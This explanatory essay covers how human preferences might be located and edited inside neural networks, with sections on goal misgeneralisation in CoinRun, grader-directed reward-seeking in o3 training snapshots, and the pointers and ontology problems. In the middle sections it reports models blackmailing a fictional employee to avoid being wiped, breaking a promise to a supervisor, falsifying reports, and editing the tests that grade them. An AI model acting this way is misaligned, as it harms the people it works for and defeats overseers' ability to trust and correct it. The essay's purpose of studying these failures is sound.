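# Putting human preferences into specific internal parts of a learned AI system

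## What does it mean to put a preference into one part of a learned system?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. Neural networks run chatbots, play games and control robots, and their users want them to bring about some outcomes and avoid others. People usually shape a network's behaviour from outside, by showing it good examples, rewarding the outputs they like and penalising the rest. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, have proposed instead finding the internal part that determines what the system aims at and writing a human preference there.

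In ordinary software this is routine. Take a delivery robot whose program gives every route a score,

score = −minutes − w × damage,

and takes the route with the highest one. Cutting through a garden takes 5 minutes and does 1 unit of damage to the flower beds. The road takes 8 minutes and does none. With w = 0 the garden scores −5 and the road −8, so the robot drives through the garden. With w = 4 the garden drops to −9, the road stays at −8, and the robot takes the road. (The switch comes at w = 3.) The number w is the preference. It sets how many minutes of delay the robot accepts to avoid one unit of damage, and an owner who cares about the flower beds can change it without touching the robot's map or its motors.

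Now suppose the program is lost and only a record of the routes it chose while w was 0 remains. Engineers train a network to copy those choices. On routes like those in the record, the network acts just as the program did, but it has no entry called w.

### Where w goes in a trained network

A network is a long series of multiplications and additions with some simple non-linear steps in between. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights. Training starts from random weights. The training algorithm runs the network on an example, measures the error in the output, works out whether slightly raising or lowering each weight would have reduced that error, and adjusts the weight slightly in that direction. After many repetitions, training ends, and the weights stay fixed when the network is used. An activation is a number that the network computes for a particular input, so the robot's weights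 are the same on every trip while its activations differ between the garden and the road. The network computes in layers, each taking the activations of earlier layers as input.

A large model has billions of weights. Developers "design the rules of training, but not the specific behaviors that emerge", according to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), and training produces a web of connections that no human can easily decipher.

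Even a network with only six weights may have no single weight equal to w. The simplest copy of the robot multiplies minutes by −1 and damage by 0, and the 0 is w. Another copy has a middle layer of two activations, a = minutes + damage and b = minutes − damage, and outputs −½a − ½b. For the garden, a is 6 and b is 4, so the score is −5. For the road, both are 8, so the score is −8. This network agrees with the simplest one on every possible route, so no record of choices could distinguish them in training, yet none of its weights is w. Setting w to 4 requires changing both output weights together, from −½ and −½ to −2½ and +1½. Changing only the weight on a to −2½ gives −17 for the garden and −24 for the road, so the robot still flattens the flower beds, and the edit has tripled its penalty on time.

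The network may also learn nothing about damage from the record, because with w = 0 damage never affected a choice. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, calls an internal summary of the situation "control sufficient" if an agent using it can do as well as one that has the full history. A copy of the w = 0 robot could discard the damage figure in its first layer, and its summary would still be control sufficient. If it did, an owner who later wanted to protect the garden would have no damage signal inside the network to attach that preference to.

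Language models can mix information across numbers in the same way, but on a far larger scale. Most of them are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a list of numbers, a vector, for each token position. This vector is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how each layer reads from the stream and adds its result back in, so that at any depth the stream is the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, and information stays in it until a later layer removes it. The stream also has no preferred set of axes. If we rotated it, and rotated every set of weights that reads from it or writes to it to match, the model would behave exactly as before. The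 design therefore gives no reason to expect entry 412 to stand for anything in particular. Information about damage, if the model has it, may lie along a direction that runs across many entries, as it does across a and b. Researchers call a pattern of activations that carries information about something a representation.

### Predicting, scoring and searching

The programmed robot did three jobs, each in a separate part. Its map, with the driving times and the damage, was a world model, the part of a system that predicts how things are and what would follow from an action. Its formula was a value function, the part that scores situations, thoughts or plans as better or worse. Its comparison of the routes was a search process, a computation that generates candidate plans and picks one by how well it meets a goal. Any system that plans has to do all three jobs, but it may not do them in separate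 parts, and the hope of editing a preference by itself depends heavily on whether it does.

Engineers can design a system to keep its goal separate from its learned predictor. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot planner of the same name from Meta, whose learned predictor has up to 8 billion weights. Given camera images and a proposed action, the predictor estimates the output that a fixed image-processing network would produce for the next frame. The user supplies one picture of the desired end state. A search procedure then looks for the sequence of actions whose predicted result is closest to that picture, and the robot starts to carry it out. The user can change the goal by changing the picture, without changing the predictor or the search. But the score depends only on the end of the plan, so the user cannot express a preference about what happens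 on the way, such as going around the flower beds, unless the damage would show in the final picture.

Training can also combine the jobs. Zhu uses the term policy for what maps an agent's observations and task to its actions, and points out that optimisation with a world model can be "amortized" into a policy's weights, after which the system acts without planning at each step. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) give an example from chess in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They took positions from 10 million human games, had the engine Stockfish evaluate the legal moves by search, and trained transformers to predict the roughly 15 billion resulting scores. The largest transformer, with 270 million weights, chose its moves by comparing its predictions for each legal move, without looking further ahead. It reached a blitz rating of 2895 against humans on the site Lichess,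 which is grandmaster level. It was weaker than Stockfish in a tournament among programs, where it rated 2299, against 2711 for the version that had produced its training data. Still, most of what Stockfish gained by searching was now in fixed weights, and there was no search left to redirect.

World models may be harder to do without. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent that performs close enough to optimally on a sufficiently varied set of simple goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. The proof covers fully observable environments and shows that the model can be extracted from the agent's policy, but not that one identifiable part of the network holds it. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, use a stricter definition. In their example of a robot vacuum cleaner,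 the network has a world model if its computation passes through a simplified state, such as the robot's position on a floor plan, that is enough to determine how the robot moves and is not a trivial by-product of the data or the task. They leave the effects of actions for later work, but a preference about damage depends on those effects.

The best evidence so far on how a trained planner arranges these jobs comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) analyzed a network that had learned the game by trial and error, with no planner built in, and found one set of components that does three jobs. "Path channels" hold the plan. They are grids of activations with one value per square of the board, and a high value means that a box on that square will be pushed in a certain direction.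 The channels also work much like a value function, since targets feed positive values into them and obstacles negative ones, which then spread along the path. The weights that link the channels encode where each push would move things, which is part of a world model.

The Sokoban network also lacks a counterpart to w. Its training reward subtracted 0.1 points for every step, and the network favours short routes, yet its path channels contain no term for length. The network extends its candidate paths a few squares at a time, so a short path reaches the box sooner, and the network tends to choose the path that connects first. The preference is in the timing of the planning process, so there is no number in the network that makes it favour short routes.

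Even a part that engineers labelled "value" may not determine what a system does. The chess network Leela has two outputs on top of shared layers, a policy head that proposes moves and a value head that predicts who will win. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) collected 8,648 puzzles in which the winning move ranked first in the middle layers but not in the final output. In 97.0% of them, the value head gave better winning chances to the position after the winning move than to the position after the policy head's choice. The network was playing without its usual external search, so the policy head alone determined the move, and editing the value head would not have changed it.

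### Three steps, and three places to make the edit

An early and very plain statement of the internal approach is John Wentworth's post *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022). Its recipe is to identify the system's internal concept for whatever people want it to pursue, identify its search process, and rewire the search to aim at the concept. That presupposes a search process which one can aim, and the chess transformer and the Sokoban network show why this is a lot to presuppose. A looser version of the recipe still applies to systems without one:

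1. Say what is preferred in terms that the system has.
2. Find the part that fixes its goal.
3. Write the preference there without breaking the rest.

Each step can fail while the others succeed. The robot's owner may want the flower beds left alone, while the closest signal in the network responds to bumpy ground. Or the network may have the right signal, but the part that weighs it may be missing or spread over many places. Researchers look for that part with probes (small classifiers that read a property off the activations), activation patching (replacing activations from one run with those from another) and sparse autoencoders (second networks that rewrite activations as a few features). An edit in the right place can still do harm, as the change to a single output weight did. When the third step succeeds, the robot pursues a different goal but navigates as well as before, which is called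 retargeting.

The edit can go into the weights, the activations, or the training process. A change to the weights lasts and affects every input. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that extend paths by 1.4, which let a network trained only on 10 × 10 boards solve a 40 × 40 level. This edit improved an ability without changing the goal. A change to activations lasts only as long as someone keeps applying it. Taufeeque and colleagues also overwrote the box and agent channels in the same network, which changed its next move in 88% of the cases they tried. A change to training shapes what the weights become. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2026) describes language models trained with few non-zero weights so that people could follow the connections. The sparser models were easier to read but less capable.

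The most common edit to activations is the steering vector. If h is the vector of activations at some layer, the edited version is

h' = h + αv,

where v is a fixed direction and α is a number that sets how hard to push. To get v, researchers run the model on two sets of examples, one that shows the behaviour they want and one that shows the opposite, and subtract the mean activations on the unwanted set from the mean on the wanted set. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) traces the method from a single contrasting pair of prompts to averages over many pairs. *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026) notes that people usually pick the layer by testing on examples they have held back. For language models the addition goes into the residual stream at every step of generation, and because no weights change it costs far less than further training, as *VIAS* (2026) points out.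 It works on robots too: in *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026), one of the methods under comparison takes v from a robot's successful attempts at a task minus its failures.

In the six-weight robot, the garden route produces the activations (6, 4), and a route of the same length that does no damage produces (5, 5). The formula gives v = (6, 4) − (5, 5) = (1, −1), which is exactly the direction in which the network represents damage. But adding αv to the garden's activations gives a score of −½(6 + α) − ½(4 − α) = −5 for any α, because the output weights don't use this direction. In the version with w = 4, the same addition lowers the score by 4 for every unit of α. So adding this vector can make a robot that already avoids damage react as if there were more of it, but can't make a robot that ignores damage start avoiding it.

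Something similar happens in real, nonlinear networks. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, had three language models navigate a small grid with hidden obstacles, and trained probes to estimate the value of each possible move from the activations. At 34% to 58% of decision points, depending on the model, the probe identified the best move but the model chose a worse one. The reverse happened at most 1.8% of the time. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction had weak and inconsistent effects on the choice. It worked better to measure how the activations shift when a move's value really changes, for instance when a free cell becomes blocked, and to add that shift instead. On a second task, a simulated web shop that scores purchases from 0 to 1, a controller that used the probe to decide when to apply such a push raised one model's average score from 0.358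 to 0.452.

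## Why might training on behaviour not be enough?

If training on behaviour reliably gave a system the right goal, nobody would need to search its network for the part that fixes that goal. The case for searching runs in four steps:

1. Many different internal goals produce the same behaviour in training.
2. Those goals produce different behaviour in new situations.
3. Tests of behaviour may not show which of the goals a system has.
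4. So reliable control needs a hold on whatever fixes the goal inside the system.

The delivery robot shows how the first two steps work. Suppose the engineers find an old log of the scores that the program gave when w was 4, and train a network to reproduce them. Suppose also that every garden in the log is bumpy, with one unit of bumps for each unit of damage. The network can then match all the scores with

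score = −minutes − p × damage − q × bumps

for any p and q that add up to 4. One day the robot comes to a smooth lawn. Crossing it takes 5 minutes and does 1 unit of damage, while the road takes 8 minutes. With p = 4 and q = 0, the lawn scores −9 and the robot takes the road. With p = 1 and q = 3, the lawn scores −6 and the robot drives across it. Nothing in the log favours the first network over the second, so the result may depend on which signal is easier to compute from the camera images. One smooth lawn in the log would have forced p to 4, but the engineers would have had to think of it.

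### Inner and outer alignment

Outer alignment is the match between what developers want and the objective they train a system on. Inner alignment is the match between that objective and what the trained system pursues. If the owner cares about the flower beds, the earlier record with w = 0 fails on outer alignment, because even a system that copied it perfectly would flatten them. The log with w = 4 reflects the right objective, but a network that learns p = 1 and q = 3 from it fails on inner alignment.

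The terms come from a debate about mesa-optimization, a special case in which training produces a system that runs a search of its own. The goal of that search may differ from the one the designers specified. But a network can go wrong in much the same way without searching for anything. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) call this broader failure goal misgeneralisation. They study reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error with a numerical reward. An agent misgeneralises its goal if, in a new environment, it still acts capably but earns little reward, apparently because it is pursuing something else. A badly chosen reward leads to a different failure, in which the system earns a high reward for doing the wrong thing.

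To make "appears to be pursuing" precise, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a path τ that the system takes. On one, the system is an agent with some reward R that it tries to earn. On the other, it is a device that follows some fixed rule d. Each explanation gives the path a probability:

P_agent(τ) = Σ_R P(τ | R) × prior(R)

P_device(τ) = Σ_d P(τ | d) × prior(d)

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the reward in the new environment is low and P_agent is, on average, higher than P_device. Both sums were computed for policies in a small grid world. One policy kept going to where the goal had been in training, and its probability of being an agent was 0.9999, the same as for a policy that found the goal wherever it was. The probability was 0.07 for a policy that had memorised one route and got stuck when it started elsewhere. For larger environments, the sums quickly become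 impractical to compute.

This definition concerns only behaviour, so a system could meet it without having any internal part that represents a goal. Langosco and colleagues say that their experiments do not demonstrate mesa-optimization.

### CoinRun

Their best-known experiment uses *CoinRun*, a simple platform game. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to test whether agents could cope with levels they had not seen in training. The character starts at the far left, dodges obstacles and earns a reward only for the single coin, at the far right. A program generates the levels, so an agent can have as many different ones as it needs.

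The training levels varied, but the coin was always in the same position, so "get the coin" and "go right" always led to the same place. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels of this kind, with a reward of 10 for the coin and 0 for everything else, and then tested them on levels with the coin in a random reachable spot. The agents still ran and dodged competently, but they generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level.

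This can be hard to see from a success rate alone. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same problem, trained an agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps and found that it got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, because a character running right often hits a coin in its way. The difference could come from avoiding monsters and lava a little better, so it doesn't show that the trained agent wanted the coin even some of the time.

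The agents might have learned to go right, but because the coin had always been next to a wall, they might instead have learned to go to the wall. Langosco and colleagues tested this using the agents' two outputs. The actor chose the moves, and the critic estimated future reward, which the training algorithm used to improve the actor. On 950 images from the game, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall in 114 runs, and every time it went through and kept moving right, even though the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall. So the critic had learned to value the wall, the actor had learned to move right, and neither had learned that the coin was the goal. Anyone who took the critic's estimates as the agent's goal would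 have identified the wrong goal, and the same mistake is possible with the chess network whose value head is ignored.

Other games gave similar results. One was a maze with cheese in it, and researchers later looked inside a related agent and edited it. In another game, agents earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key, and they trained with twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agents went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chests, although half the keys were now useless. Another agent, which had learned to find a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. It's hard to call that a mistake, because nothing in its training indicated whether the colour or the shape mattered.

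The problem in CoinRun was also easy to fix. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which repeated the experiment, reports that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. CoinRun therefore strongly supports the first two steps of the four-step argument but only weakly supports the other two. A behavioural test, moving the coin, exposed the problem, and moving the coin in training fixed it without anyone finding where the network stored its goal. The researchers did, however, need to know in advance which two things to separate.

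### Language models that aim at the grader

Developers now train large language models with a great deal of reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader scores the model's answers, for instance by running tests on its code. The grader may have the same role here as the right-hand end of the level. A model could learn to do what its users want, or it could learn to predict what the grader will reward and do that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call the second tendency reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*.

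More varied training helped in CoinRun because moving the coin meant that an agent that always went right lost reward. It may not help with a model that correctly predicts its grader, because that model earns full reward in every environment and training never penalises it. More variety might even make reward-seeking more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) sets out a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that more varied training, at fixed compute, favours strategies that work across environments, which include seeking reward.

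Asking a model which goal it has, or giving it a prompt in which the grader and the user conflict, doesn't settle which goal it has either. In some of Højmark and colleagues' transcripts, a model recognised that the conflict was a test and sided with the user because it reasoned that the real grader would reward that. A model can also suspect a test without saying so. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained a system to turn activations into readable text (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*), and in an audit of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 it found cases of such unstated suspicion.

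Højmark and colleagues got round this by changing what the model knew. They took two copies of the same model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and style guides. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's grader rewards double quotation marks in code while users prefer single ones. The other copy's documents have it the other way round. The documents describe what each side prefers and never show a model acting on it. Then both copies write code, with no mention of graders or preferences in the prompt. If R is the share of programs that use double quotes, the measure is

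gap = R(grader wants double, users want single) − R(grader wants single, users want double).

A model that only served its users would have a gap of −1, and one that only served the grader would have a gap of +1. For averages across features, they used log-odds instead of plain shares, because a habit that is nearly universal or nearly absent has little room to change. They also tested conflicts between the grader and OpenAI's leadership, and between the grader and invented European law, and tried two other choices of coding style. To check the method, they applied it to models they had trained to please one party. It identified the right party in nearly every comparison. The exception was a model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks.

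The main experiment used four snapshots from the reinforcement learning of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, before any safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's influence on the model grew from the early snapshots to the late ones, whichever other party the experiment set against it. The balance between pairs of other parties changed comparatively little, so the late snapshots had not simply become more responsive to documents about authority. The increase was pronounced on short Python problems and on one set of tasks in which the model worked as an agent with tools, but smaller and less certain on two other sets.

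Quotation marks are harmless, so they ran a second version in which the documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means and OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty, or the reverse. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish the task. The late snapshot broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded completion, and 9% when they said it rewarded honesty. The figures for the early snapshot were 40% and 24%. A second test, about falsifying regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

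The method also detected models that another group, Redwood Research, had trained to cheat by editing the tests that graded them. On one measure of style, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 percentage points for the open model gpt-oss-120b and 86 for its cheating version. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points.

These results come from one training run of one family of models, on mostly short tasks, and the o3 snapshots had no safety training, so the 87% is not an estimate for a released product. The fine-tuning could also have changed more than the model's information about the grader. Still, I find it hard to explain away a gap that grows with training when the grader is involved and barely changes otherwise.

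 Confounds of that kind should affect every pairing.

Wider experience at Anthropic also suggests that training on behaviour may not be enough. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape the character of Claude, the company's model, often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a team's judgement in a planning document, so it is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment, but the team works with the models every day. Lindsey also expects problems to become harder to catch by reading what models write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

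Cleaning the training examples may help less than one would hope. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied unwanted habits that a Gemini model had picked up from example answers, including blackmail in a contrived test. For some small sets of prompts, replacing the answers with another model's answers removed the habit, but deleting the prompts did not. The model had apparently learned the habit from something other than openly bad examples.

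### Training that carried over

The best evidence against the worry also comes from Anthropic and also concerns blackmail. In one fictional scenario, a model reads in a company's emails that an employee who is having an affair is about to wipe it. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the employee in up to 96% of runs, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*. The longer technical account, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), describes what Anthropic tried next.

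Most of the experiments on this used Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22% of runs on average across three scenarios (blackmail, sabotage of research, and framing someone for a crime). Training it on about 10,000 examples of a model behaving well in similar scenarios, or 30 million tokens, lowered the rate only to 15%. When the answers in the examples also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%, and 85 million tokens of these examples lowered it to about 1%. But this training did not improve the model's results on a separate, automated audit of its behaviour, so it had little effect beyond the scenarios tested.

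The researchers then tried examples that looked nothing like the test. A user asks for advice on an ethical problem, and the model gives a thoughtful answer in line with its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. The model has no tools and faces no dilemma of its own. Training on just 3 million tokens of this advice worked as well on the three scenarios as training on the 85 million tokens of close imitations, and the resulting model also did best on the audit's overall measure of misbehaviour. The quality of the answers mattered a lot. Without the last step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better, the rate was 19%.

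Documents also had an effect when Kutasov and colleagues trained models on texts about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave admirably. None of these texts was aimed at the blackmail scenario, but a large set cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a smaller model, the benefit of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness tasks, whereas a superficial change might well have disappeared.

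Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on the blackmail test. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had trained on close imitations of it, but later models had not. (Those later models may have read about the test, which Anthropic published in 2025. The models in the experiments had finished their initial training before then.)

Other recent work suggests that this holds in more than one scenario. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents looked for training methods to mitigate ten known failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not optimised for, in long audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. However, people already knew how to measure all ten failures, which makes this the easy case.

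Kutasov and colleagues also found some narrow generalisation. Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Models also gave different answers about "what Claude thinks" and "what you think", and this gap remained even in Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to game its grader if its training rewards that. Their results and Højmark and colleagues' can both be right, because good training can generalise well beyond its examples, but we can't tell from a low rate of blackmail why the rate is low.

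### Which conclusion follows

Good behaviour in familiar situations is weak evidence about a system's goal. Passing a test that resembles the training rules out very few goals, just as the robot's log did. Behaving well in a situation unlike any in training rules out more, because fewer goals would lead to good behaviour in both. The transfer from giving advice to acting under pressure therefore deserves more weight than the zero scores of models that had practised the test.

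Training can sometimes select between goals that fit the same examples, contrary to the fourth step of the argument, so it doesn't follow that people must find and edit the goal inside the network. In CoinRun, moving the coin from its usual place in a few training levels was enough. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained language models on documents about a specification of good behaviour before fine-tuning them. Two models given identical fine-tuning ended up with different values, depending on which specification their documents described. This confirms that the same examples can lead to different goals, and it shows that developers can influence the outcome without knowing where in the network the values sit.

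Behavioural tests can also work better than the third step suggests. Højmark and colleagues distinguished pleasing the grader from pleasing the user by observing what models did. They had to alter the models' weights to set up the comparison, but they did not have to find a representation of the grader. They doubt that this method will keep working, since a more capable model might notice that someone had changed its beliefs and hide its preferences.

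There is a stronger case that internal control would help than that it is necessary. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* describes current practice as "guess-and-check", in which developers train a model, test it, adjust the training and start again, with no way to steer in between. Goodfire sells the alternative, so its description calls for some caution, but few developers would call it unfair. Examining a model's internals can also reveal things that its behaviour doesn't. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 represents environments that are easy to cheat in differently from those that are not. They also cite its finding that pushing the model's activations away from the representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

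Direct access to an AI's goal would be most useful where developers can't test its behaviour. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) calls situations in which an AI could go rogue and succeed "dangerous inputs". Developers can't put a powerful system in such a situation to see what happens, so they have to rely on evidence from safer ones, and a system that can tell the difference may behave differently.

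But behaviour can be just as ambiguous when engineers edit the network directly. Suppose they find what looks like p in the robot's network and set it to 4. If they test the robot only in bumpy gardens, it will behave correctly whether they changed the weight on damage or the weight on bumps. Editing the network avoids this problem only if the engineers have some other way of knowing what the part they changed refers to.

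## What in the system could a human preference refer to?

Suppose engineers can read every number in the robot's network and want to attach the owner's preference to the signal for damage. They first have to decide what "damage" means. The owner cares whether the flowers are healthy, and judges that by looking at the leaves and soil, sometimes wrongly. The owner doesn't mean crushed petals in a camera image, because the robot could avoid those by pointing its camera at the sky. The owner doesn't mean some arrangement of the garden's molecules either, having never thought about them.

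Wentworth (2020) argues in *The Pointers Problem* that nearly all human preferences are about things people infer rather than observe directly. People care about trees, cars and other people, but only light reaches their eyes, and they infer the rest. Quantities that a model infers in this way are called latent variables, and Wentworth claims that human values are a function of the latent variables in people's own world models. To the person, such a variable feels like a pointer to something real. The pointers problem is to say what, if anything, it points to in the world or in an AI's world model.

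### Utility as a function of latent variables

Wentworth represents the human as an idealised agent whose world model is a network of causes and effects. Let X be all the variables in that model, most of them latent, and let u(X) be how good the agent considers a state of the world. The agent picks the action A that maximises

E[u(X) | do(A)],

which is the average value of u that its own model predicts if it does A. (The "do" means that the agent sets A itself, so only the effects of A change.)

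The function u takes the true values of the variables as inputs. The agent wants the flowers to be healthy, not just to believe that they are. But it can act only on its estimate of u, and an observer learns only which action had the highest estimate. Three of Wentworth's examples show how poorly the observed choice can reflect u.

In the first, an AI shows someone pictures from possible worlds and asks for a ranking. In one world a genocide is under way in a country that gets little attention, but none of the pictures show it, so the person ranks that world level with a peaceful one. The person ranks another world low because its pictures include news photographs of mass graves. The AI can fit these answers perfectly by mistaking the person's estimate of u for u itself and concluding that people dislike mass graves in the news. It will then favour worlds in which killings stay hidden.

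Having the AI pursue the real thing makes sense for genocide, because there is a fact about whether people are dying. It is harder to apply when someone wants the ghosts of their ancestors to be happy. If there are no ghosts, one of u's inputs corresponds to nothing, and it's unclear what the "true" value of u would be. An AI could probably ignore the ghosts if the person only lights incense for them now and then. That would be harder if all the person's reasons for being honest and looking after relatives depended on what the ancestors would feel, because ignoring the ghosts would remove those reasons too.

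In the third example, the happiness of people one will never meet, u can't be inferred from choices. Let u = H + S, where H is a friend's happiness and S is the happiness of a stranger whom the agent's actions never affect. When the agent compares two actions, E[S] is the same for both and cancels, so only H matters. An agent with u = H − S, who wishes the stranger ill, would make the same choices, so we couldn't tell the two agents apart even with a complete record of perfectly rational behaviour. The difference matters when a powerful AI acts on the agent's behalf, because the AI's actions may affect the stranger.

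Asking people to rank the AI's possible actions, instead of pictures of the results, doesn't avoid this problem. They would have to predict what each action leads to, which may take more thought than they can manage or a more accurate world model than they have. Their model may not include some actions at all. Wentworth gives the example of a premodern thinker asked to judge genetic engineering.

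An AI meant to help therefore faces a dilemma. It can plan with the human's world model, in which u has a clear meaning, but that model predicts poorly, so the plans may fail. If it uses its own, better model instead, that model may not contain the variables that u takes as inputs. A more capable AI would still face this dilemma, because the mismatch comes partly from errors in the human's model, which engineers don't control.

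One suggestion from the later debate is to keep the human's variable but let the AI estimate it. A gardener who knows nothing about plant disease can still trust a botanist's opinion of the roses more than their own. Similarly, people could ask an AI to use whichever model they believe best tracks the things they care about. This seems right when both sides are thinking about the same thing, as the gardener and the botanist are. But people would need some way to recognise an AI that was only telling them what they wanted to hear.

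### Diamonds after a change in physics

An AI's concepts may also fit the preference at first and stop fitting later. A model's ontology is the set of things it treats as existing. An ontology shift is a change in the model's concepts, and it can leave a goal stated in the old ones without a clear meaning. *Ontology identification problem*, an article on the AI alignment wiki Arbital, gives the standard example, an AI that makes diamonds. The article uses this goal because it seems so easy to define. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms.

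Programmers who know about atoms but not nuclei might build an AI whose world model treats each atom as a basic object with a type number (6 for carbon) and a list of the atoms it is bonded to. The AI's goal is to make diamonds, written as code that counts the type-6 objects whose list contains exactly four other type-6 objects. This works until experiments reveal the nucleus and the AI switches to a model made of protons, neutrons and electrons. Nothing in the new model has type 6. The code still runs, but it returns 0 for every plan, so the AI has no reason to prefer making diamonds to burning them.

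Arbital describes an AI that can consider only universes made of classical atoms. To explain the results of quantum experiments, it has to suppose that a giant computer made of atoms is simulating quantum physics and controlling what the AI's webcam shows. The AI then tries to make diamonds in the universe outside that computer, and nobody knows what this would look like from inside our universe.

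A chemist would just say that a carbon atom had turned out to be a nucleus with six protons and some electrons around it. Arbital calls this repair utility rebinding and treats a general rule for it as an open problem. Even here the repair involves a choice. Carbon-14 has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon but forms the same bonds, so the old model didn't need to distinguish them. Suppose one plan makes 900 units of ordinary diamond and another makes 1,000 units from carbon-14. The second plan is better only if carbon-14 counts. It does count in Arbital's *Diamond maximizer*, because someone chose a definition that allows any number of neutrons. A similar choice about what "person" means could settle how much chimpanzees matter.

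*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) proposes a way to translate an agent's goal automatically from an old model of the world to a new one. In one example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It then learns there are five positions. The method looks for a map φ from the new positions to the old ones, and a second map back, that let each model match as closely as possible the other's predictions of where moves lead and what the agent sees. If U is the old utility function, a new position s gets the value U(φ(s)).

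In the best solution, the two new ends mapped to the two old ends, the new second and fourth positions mapped to the old second and third, and the new middle position was split almost evenly between those two. The agent therefore still goes to the right-hand end. If its goal had been the third of the four old positions, the same map would have given a value of 1 to the new fourth position and about 0.5 to the middle one. That is a reasonable compromise, but it isn't obviously what anyone wanted. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc, and it requires too much computation for large models.

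A commenter on Arbital's page objects that the whole problem is an artifact of the toy example, because nobody would really define "diamond" by hand. On this view, a system that learned from experience what the word refers to could repeat that learning process after its model of physics changed, much as chemists did. This is a good objection to the type-6 story, and it suggests that a preference should attach to a concept that keeps updating. But it's less reassuring for people who want to edit a network. If they tie a preference to one pattern of activations and the network continues to learn, the concept may move to a different pattern while the preference stays tied to the old one. According to Arbital's page, trouble would start well before the AI discovers new physics, when it finds a more efficient way to represent diamonds.

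### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The dilemma would be much less serious if better world models normally kept the variables that people care about. The natural abstraction hypothesis gives a reason to expect this. *Natural Abstraction*, a short overview of the idea, states that the information about a system that matters far away from it is much simpler than the system itself. According to the hypothesis, these simple summaries are the concepts people ordinarily use, and many different kinds of mind would learn roughly the same ones.

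Wentworth's favourite example is a gas. Every collision between two molecules multiplies any uncertainty about their velocities, so an observer soon loses track of the details. Wentworth explains in *The Plan* (2025), a yearly account of this research, that only the gas's energy, volume and number of molecules still help to predict its motion. The loss of detail comes from the physics of the gas, so a human, an alien and a superintelligence would all end up using the same few quantities.

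Showing that two minds share a concept is harder when their internal structures are very different. In an example from *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, Alice thinks of a series of numbers as rolls of a biased die, while Bob predicts the same numbers with a big neural network. They would offer the same odds on any bet, but Bob's network might not contain anything that corresponds to Alice's idea of the bias. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove conditions under which it must.

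Let X₁ and X₂ be two things that both agents can observe. A latent variable Λ is a natural latent over them if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)
- Redundancy: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂

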